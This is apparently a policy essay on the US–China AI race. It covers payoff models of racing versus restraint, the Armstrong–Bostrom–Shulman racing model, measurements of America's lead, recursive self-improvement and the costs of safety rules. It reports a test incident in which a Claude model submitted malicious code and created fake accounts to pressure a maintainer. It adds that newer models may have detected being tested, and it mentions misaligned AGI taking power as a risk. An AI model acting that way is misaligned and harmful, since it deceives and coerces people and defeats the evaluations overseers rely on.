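Many supporters of racing think the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma, revise its payoffs in three steps, and also arrive at a trust dilemma. The numbers below show how good each outcome would be for one country.

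| View | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

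Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name five dangers that racing to build AGI would increase. Misaligned AGI might take power, people might use obedient AGI to dominate others, or a country might start a war to prevent its rival from getting AGI. A series of disruptions might also make society collapse, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first danger. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to build, and AI progress can speed up that work only to a limited extent.

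Supporters of racing reasonably reply that alignment researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that researchers also need time with each system. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models, so they learn less from it before a more dangerous one arrives.

Yet these dangers alone don't change what a self-interested country should do. In the second row of the table, racing is still better whether the other side holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Listing the dangers of a race therefore gives neither country a reason to stop first, unless those dangers would make a race worse than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but set it aside. Whether it holds depends on how much weight a government gives to extinction.

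Countries have less reason to race towards AGI if they expect to gain less by winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI might dominate rivals that are 15 levels of capability behind but not those that are only one level behind. Theft and sabotage would make a 15-level gap hard to open. Cooperation would make joint restraint more attractive still, because the two countries could share safety research and agree on testing.

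The final payoffs also imply how much trust each side would need. A country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, or more than about 33% under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. All these payoffs are illustrative, so neither percentage should guide diplomacy, but the difference shows that the trust required depends heavily on the value assigned to cooperation.

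Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. Satellites can see very large data centers, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could help with the rest. They admit that inspectors might learn military secrets, a risk that has made arms control rare. But they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI, so inspectors would not need to see much else.

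This seems the weakest part of their case. The same laboratories and chips serve both commercial AI and superintelligence, as with Beall's two races, so an inspector might struggle to tell when a commercial product had become a forbidden project. Inspection will also get harder if developers learn to train such systems with fewer chips or across many smaller sites. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore give researchers years to work on alignment, but it probably wouldn't remove the danger permanently.

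Deterrence is another possibility. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national security commission, has proposed with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that governments threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this would be wise. If developers protected their data centers well against hackers, a missile strike might be the only sabotage a government could still threaten.

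### Why the leader cuts corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how competition erodes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

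Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how bad it thinks the other team's victory would be. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader would like to be completely safe, but if it is too careful, its rival can skip precautions and overtake it. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the rival has to reduce its own safety to just below s − 0.3, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect a value of s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The rival will accept second place only if this value is at least s − 0.3, so s can be no higher than 0.3 ÷ e. In general, the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity, up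 to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss political language, but race framing could increase the risk by raising enmity. A politician who calls China a "supervillain" is in effect telling Americans that e, the model's measure of enmity, is close to 1. The second and third rows show that halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling the lead, so each side of the debate can cite the model. It supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead allows more caution, but it also shows that a friendlier relationship would do the same.

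The calculation above counts only the enmity of the team in second place, because the leader is trying to avoid provoking that team into racing recklessly. If America is ahead, what matters is how much China would dread an American victory. On that view, insulting China does less harm than promising "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance, because Chinese officials learn from the promise what losing would mean. Offers to share the benefits of AI, like those that Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose, should reduce the danger if China believes them.

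The number of competitors also matters. If capability varies as widely as safety, the model's average risk of disaster with maximum enmity is about 67% for two teams and 83% for five. This is a concern for a country with several leading laboratories, which could race one another even if America and China stopped competing.

The model also implies that openness can increase risk. With two teams and maximum enmity, the average risk falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Teams have the most reason to gamble when they know they are close rivals. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

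These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure America's lead as 0.3 or China's enmity as 0.5, and the model leaves out a great deal. Every team in it has the same enmity and chooses its level of safety only once, and no regulator can force them all to be careful. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested that teams might need some safety for their AI to be effective at all, which is the idea behind the negative alignment tax.

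The model may be too optimistic because it excludes enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race might think this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "better dead than Red."

### Restraint and alignment in 2026

A safety test is useful only if someone can act on a bad result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ability "capability restraint," a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Without it, a company could find that its next model was too dangerous to release and then release it anyway because a competitor was about to do the same.

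In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Critics gave this as one of their reasons in November for calling it "not a safe AI company," according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Officials shouldn't rely on voluntary pauses, since even Anthropic, which has made safety central to its public identity, won't promise to stop alone. There is a reasonable case for its position, because a company that pauses alone may only lose ground to less careful ones. But this is how a race to the bottom works, with each competitor relaxing its safeguards because the others might.

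The decision supports a common rule for all developers more clearly than it supports a change in how officials talk about an AI race. Anthropic's closest competitors include other American companies, which would have put just as much pressure on Anthropic if no politician had ever mentioned China.

An incident in July showed that alignment is also unfinished. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." Rendall and colleagues cite the institute's incident report as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules.

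The incident counts against treating alignment as a detail that developers can finish after they win, though it doesn't show that a more capable system would seize power. It also doesn't show how the model would usually behave for customers, because the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. When the institute repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from detecting the test.

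Hegseth was willing to accept imperfect alignment to move faster, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration as a whole has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. That fairly describes its earlier policy, but the voluntary accord of September 29 asked companies to monitor alignment.

### Talking while racing

Supporters of the race framing can reply that gentler language from Washington would not stop rivals from competing, because companies want customers and governments want stronger armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't fully answer this objection, because they take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They say such certainty is unrealistic, and that each country's restraint makes the other's more likely.

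Diplomacy in 2026 suggests that talk of an AI race can at least coexist with cooperation. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks on AI safety as one of the most important results. The two governments then planned a meeting for mid-September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that it would be their first official discussion devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that the meeting went ahead even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

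After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's announcement called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The announcements were otherwise nearly identical, so the governments could cooperate without agreeing on what to call the subject.

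The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

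These talks are evidence against any claim that calling AI a race makes cooperation impossible, but their results are still limited. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise about military decisions would work. If both sides kept that promise, it could reduce the danger that an automated system starts a war, but it would not prevent a laboratory from losing control of a model during training.

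A shortage of expertise could also limit the talks. The Asia Society warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process." An earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly partly because America sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. More money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might therefore help diplomacy more than a change of vocabulary would.

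It is hard to know whether the talks would have achieved more if American officials had spoken less about winning, because China might have trusted them more or seen less reason to negotiate. The evidence fits the claim that race rhetoric makes agreement harder, but it doesn't show how much harder.

### When warnings feed the race

Talking about risk can also encourage a race. A warning that superintelligence would be powerful enough to rule the world gives a government reason both to stop others from building it and to build it first. The founders of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 responded to their worries about the dangers of AI by starting new laboratories. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually increase the danger, even if they mean well.

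Rendall and colleagues concede that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may fail to prepare for a loss of control, but are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. Convincing every government that the first superintelligence would be decisive might therefore make an accident less likely but an attack more likely.

It matters which risk advocates emphasize. Emphasizing military dominance divides the United States and China, because one side's advantage is the other's defeat, while emphasizing loss of control gives them a common interest, because a system that nobody controlled would threaten both. Advocates should also explain that such a system would endanger the country that built it, or officials may conclude that they need to fear only other countries' AI.

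A government that took this message seriously could act without waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share alignment methods with their rivals. Countries would have to choose carefully which methods to share, since one that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army. But a technique for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers could protect Americans even when Chinese developers use it.

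## Whether there is a race that can be won

A country can win a race to AGI only if another country is also trying to build it, a lead lasts long enough to be useful, and there is some point at which the race is won. The evidence is much better on some of these conditions than on others, though people who call the race a myth often doubt all three and people who want to win it tend to assume all three.

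### Whether China is trying to build AGI first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the supposed US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage at length. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story. He thinks the real race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some of these companies helped persuade Washington that it is in a race with China.

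He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, reported in The Wire China the same year that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably an inadequate one. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government was instead promoting the use of AI throughout the economy.

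China's main program for AI adoption is the AI+ Initiative. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines set targets of more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models well short of AGI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is harder to interpret. It mentions "embodied AI," meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines. This could be a plan for better factories. But American Affairs presents embodied AI as one of several Chinese views about how AI should develop, alongside the belief that larger language models will lead to AGI, so some supporters of embodied AI may also be aiming for AGI.

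A crash program would also need a great deal of computing power under one authority, and China's has mostly been dispersed. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan says state-owned companies and government agencies spent years installing their own servers, which left small, scattered data centers competing for the same scarce chips. In July 2026 officials and engineers presented a decades-long effort to join the country's computing resources into a single grid and make computing as easy to use as electric light, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The grid would mainly help ordinary businesses, though a government that controlled it could later reserve part of it for one laboratory.

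Some Chinese companies are much more openly interested in AGI than their government is. *American Affairs* reports that the chief executives of Zhipu and Moonshot have said their mission is to reach it by scaling up language models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step toward superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that competes more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

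DeepSeek and Moonshot are important exceptions, however, because they made the strongest Chinese models of 2026. It is also inconsistent to describe the ambitions of OpenAI and Anthropic as a race while dismissing similar ambitions at DeepSeek and Moonshot as talk.

*Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes instead that the two countries are in a race to build AGI, and that Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government share that goal. It also warns that the United States has no reliable system for tracking China's progress. If that is right, the absence of a visible Manhattan Project is less reassuring than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke suggest. Other evidence, such as the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in AI investment and Beijing's advice to AI leaders to avoid traveling to America,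 shows that China considers AI strategically important, but not that the government expects AGI soon.

China's treatment of American chips is more revealing. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, Beijing required those customers to get its approval too. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold them none by the spring of 2026. If Beijing expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, it would probably take every good chip it could get. It might well protect its own chipmakers instead if it expected the contest to last decades.

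On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes an exemption for technology that is already public and simpler licensing for open-source exports. Beijing now seems to see some AI know-how as worth withholding. But the draft doesn't stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, which Beijing would have a strong reason to do if it thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a decisive advantage.

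Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government seems to be pursuing adoption and independence from American suppliers. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. They also point out that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it agreed to sell China the H200. Chinese officials can also read American proposals, such as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 advice that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

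### How far ahead America is

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which users of the comparison site Arena ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until a month earlier. It also cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to twelve months might have disappeared.

Six days later, the American and British governments' testing institutes reported that the same model trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so on about 20. Both results can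 be accurate, because voting for the better chatbot answer does not test whether a model can break into a network.

Comparing models across many tasks requires a common scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), takes one from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises toward 100% as ability increases. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when American models first matched the ability of the Chinese model.

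Using this method in April 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, its model appeared only two months behind. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal scores in mathematics contests, but on a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were eight to ten months behind the best closed ones on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train their models on public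 questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

The same problem affected comparisons in the autumn. On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. On October 27, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or hidden answers. On the new version, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader, up from 3 on the old version. It had the highest score of any model on one programming test but scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for the best American model.

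Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measures the gap in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He takes an open-weight model's score on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so any single figure depends partly on when models are released.

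The research group Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026) argues in a December 6 commentary, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), that the gap is widening again.

| Period | Who measured it | Chinese model | Distance behind the best American model |
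|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | The best at each date | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| October 27, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 points (46 against 58) |
| December 3, 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 6, 2026 | Qi | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points (47 against 65) |

These measurements don't cover models that laboratories haven't released, so the real lead could be longer or shorter. But three to eight months is well below the two-year lead that Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted America to have before it slowed down for safety. If American developers took his six-month pause now, they would end it about two months ahead by CAISI's estimate, or three months behind by Raschka's.

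### Why the lead neither disappears nor grows

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lasting lead is unlikely because advances leak to competitors. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the company's first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed on a large scale, so competitors knew where to direct their efforts. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up can speed up its competitors too.

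Know-how also spreads in more ordinary ways. Google published the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Some Chinese developers have learned from the answers of American models. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American companies have used Chinese work too. Graylin describes how the American company Cursor announced its own advanced programming model, which turned out to be adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He also doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

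Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. A few companies and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips. A rival who understands the principles still needs factories, enormous investment, and skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down.

Frontier AI depends on algorithms, which leak quickly, and on chips, which come from an industry that leaks less of its knowledge than almost any other. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that on December 6 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's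 new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and mainly blamed a shortage of computing power.

Scarcity has also made Chinese developers more efficient. Yan said his team had improved M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months, partly by using only about 0.2% of the data in the model's calculations. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis," though he notes Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips.

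This combination may explain why the gap has lasted without becoming very large. Leakage lets Chinese developers match each American advance within months, but by then American developers have moved on. Arbel and Tokson are therefore right that any particular advantage is temporary, but they go too far if they mean that the overall lead is temporary too. In Epoch AI's data, the lead has never fallen below four months, and it can last as long as American developers keep advancing.

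Qi notes that American companies are now trying to stop others from copying their models' abilities, which would leave Chinese developers more dependent on their own chips, data and ideas. If the companies succeed, the lag should grow. But competitors will still learn what is possible from released products, as they did from o1.

A technical lead might also last commercially if customers found it hard to switch, as the White House hopes. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because AI models have few network effects, so a model doesn't become much more useful to one customer when others adopt it. Graylin cites data from the code editor Cursor showing that its users' favorite model changed almost every month in 2025. But Cursor's users can choose a model from a menu, so they can switch more easily than most customers. The White House's argument is mainly about complete systems, which are harder to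 replace.

### Whether there is a finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan compares AI with the space race, which America won by landing people on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson object that no such event would settle the AI competition. A country that gets ahead in military AI can expect its rival to catch up, so they think it could win permanently only by disabling the rival. The United States would have to conquer China, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or force it to submit by threatening annihilation. Officials should say so if this is what they mean by winning.

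History supports the objection. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Graylin adds that armed forces are slow to adopt new software. Certifying a model for American national security work can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. If an army needed a year to put a new model into use, a lead of a few months in the laboratory would give it little advantage.

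The best reason to think AI might be different is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research and takes 12 months to double its research ability. After that, it can do twice as much research each month. The next doubling will take less than 12 months if it requires less than twice as much research as the first, and longer if it requires more than twice as much.

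| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a short lead could become a large one. A rival three months behind starts with about 84% of the leader's ability. In the second row of the table, that percentage stays the same. In the first row, each doubling is faster than the last. The sixth takes less than three months, so by the end of it the rival has less than half of the leader's ability, even though it has not slowed down.

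Arbel and Tokson recognize that self-improvement is the best case for a durable lead, but reply that it would require exponential growth, which they doubt. That condition isn't quite right, because exponential growth (the second row) preserves the leader's advantage without ever producing a winner. The rival would fall further behind only if growth were faster than exponential, as in the first row.

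Even growth from AI self-improvement would eventually stop, because chips and electricity are finite. A rival three months behind would then catch up in about three months, if it could obtain the same resources. Self-improvement would therefore give the leader a large but brief advantage. The leader would win the race only if it was able and willing to do something irreversible in that time, such as disabling the rival's data centers.

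#### Evidence of self-improvement in 2026

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites the company's securities filing. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

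AI can also finish longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that this time was doubling about every 3.6 months, and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

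There is also good evidence that people still do the most important part of the work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. In October, Artificial Analysis tested models on changes to real software projects and found that the best one produced work a project's maintainer would accept only 46% of the time. A laboratory can therefore have AI write nearly all of its code and still depend on its researchers to decide what is worth trying.

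Qi suspects that self-improvement is one reason American models have pulled ahead again. That is possible, but most of the change in October came from harder tests. The gap then grew from 12 points to 18 in under six weeks, mainly because American companies released better models while the best Chinese score hardly moved. One new model from Moonshot or DeepSeek could reverse that increase. If self-improvement were giving America a growing advantage, several successive Chinese releases should fall further behind on the same private tests. It is too early to tell whether they will.

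#### What could slow it down

Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, because each further improvement has generally required developers to multiply their computing power. They think hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit progress, and that China may be better placed to expand all three. China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, several times what the United States added, which supports their point about electricity. But they exaggerate badly when they say China added more than the entire American grid has, since 430 gigawatts is about a third of the American total.

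Chips may become a bottleneck before electricity does. AI researchers learn which ideas work by training models and comparing the results, so a laboratory whose AI produces ten times as many ideas still needs enough chips to test them. A chip shortage would slow AI self-improvement everywhere, but most in China if Lin is right about the difference in computing power. If developers ran short of electricity first, China would have the advantage. Whether bottlenecks will let rivals catch up therefore depends on which one comes first.

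### The view that being first matters less than use

Other scholars think both sides of the debate pay too much attention to who builds the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, most benefits the countries that spread it most widely through their economies. He says this diffusion takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs.

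In his example from the late 19th century, Germany led in chemistry, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. The United States still overtook other powers, because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and standardized parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in important parts of electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but the United States put computers to use more widely.

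Graylin applies similar reasoning to AI and thinks China has chosen the better strategy. He reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. He compares America to a hunter chasing a stag (superintelligence) that it can catch only with China's help, and China to a hunter collecting hares (the gains from using adequate AI in factories, hospitals and schools).

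These figures don't show that China is ahead in diffusion. A download may never be used, and a popular chatbot may do little for productivity. Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that observers who count patents and papers therefore overestimate its power. Running AI models also takes computing power, so the chip shortage that slows Chinese laboratories could also slow the adoption of AI in Chinese hospitals.

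In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

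This view fits neither the race framing nor the risk framing well. If AI's benefits arrive slowly through millions of decisions about how to use it, reaching AGI a few months before China matters little. The slow pace would also give people time to notice and correct dangerous behavior, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of the argument that superintelligence could suddenly escape control and kill everyone. They still worry about accidents, misuse and the concentration of power, and they want governments to make society more resilient to all three.

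The corporate AI projects that Graylin and his co-authors studied support this view so far, since most of the hardest problems were organizational. But people had to install and adapt past technologies, while an AI that could do any office job could do much of that work itself. AI might then spread considerably faster than electricity did, although laws, habits and customers' distrust would still slow it.

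The view is weakest when applied to AI laboratories. A hospital may take ten years to reorganize around a new model, but Anthropic can give one to its own engineers on the day it finishes training. It doesn't need an outside regulator's approval to do this, and its staff already know how to use the technology. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, it will do so in the organizations that adopt it fastest, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay it.

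## Whether safety rules cost the United States its lead

A lead of three to eight months is short enough that slow regulation could erase it. This worry gives the opportunity framing much of its influence on policy. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Trump delayed signing the June 2026 order by two weeks because he feared that the earlier draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

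The claim that safety rules help China depends on four others:

1. The rules impose costs on American developers.
2. Those costs delay frontier models.
3. The delay is large compared with America's lead.
4. The lost time does more harm than the rules prevent.

Almost every safety rule burdens AI companies to some extent, but whether it costs the United States its lead depends on the rule. A company can publish a safety plan without delaying anything, but if it needs a license to release a model, it has to wait until the license is granted. People who argue about "regulation" in general often use evidence about one kind of rule to attack or defend the other.

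### Abiri's three assumptions

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the law professor Gilad Abiri, is the fullest reply to the claim. Abiri describes a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," which holds that the national security benefit of each extra month of speed outweighs any danger that oversight would prevent, so countries should win first and regulate later. He argues that the doctrine depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are wrong: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead makes a country safer on balance.

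His evidence against a lasting lead is that the best American model's advantage on the comparison site Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He attributes this to cheaper computing, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. The cost of running a model, for example, fell 280-fold in about two years.

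These figures understate the US lead. The best models from both countries were approaching the highest possible score on MMLU, so the gap had to shrink. On some measures it has also stopped closing. Stanford's next annual report put America 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

A short lead is also easier to lose. If America is three months ahead, a three-month delay erases its lead. Abiri's evidence is a good reply to people who would give up safety for permanent dominance, but it doesn't show that rules would leave the lead intact.

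#### Whether rules slow developers down

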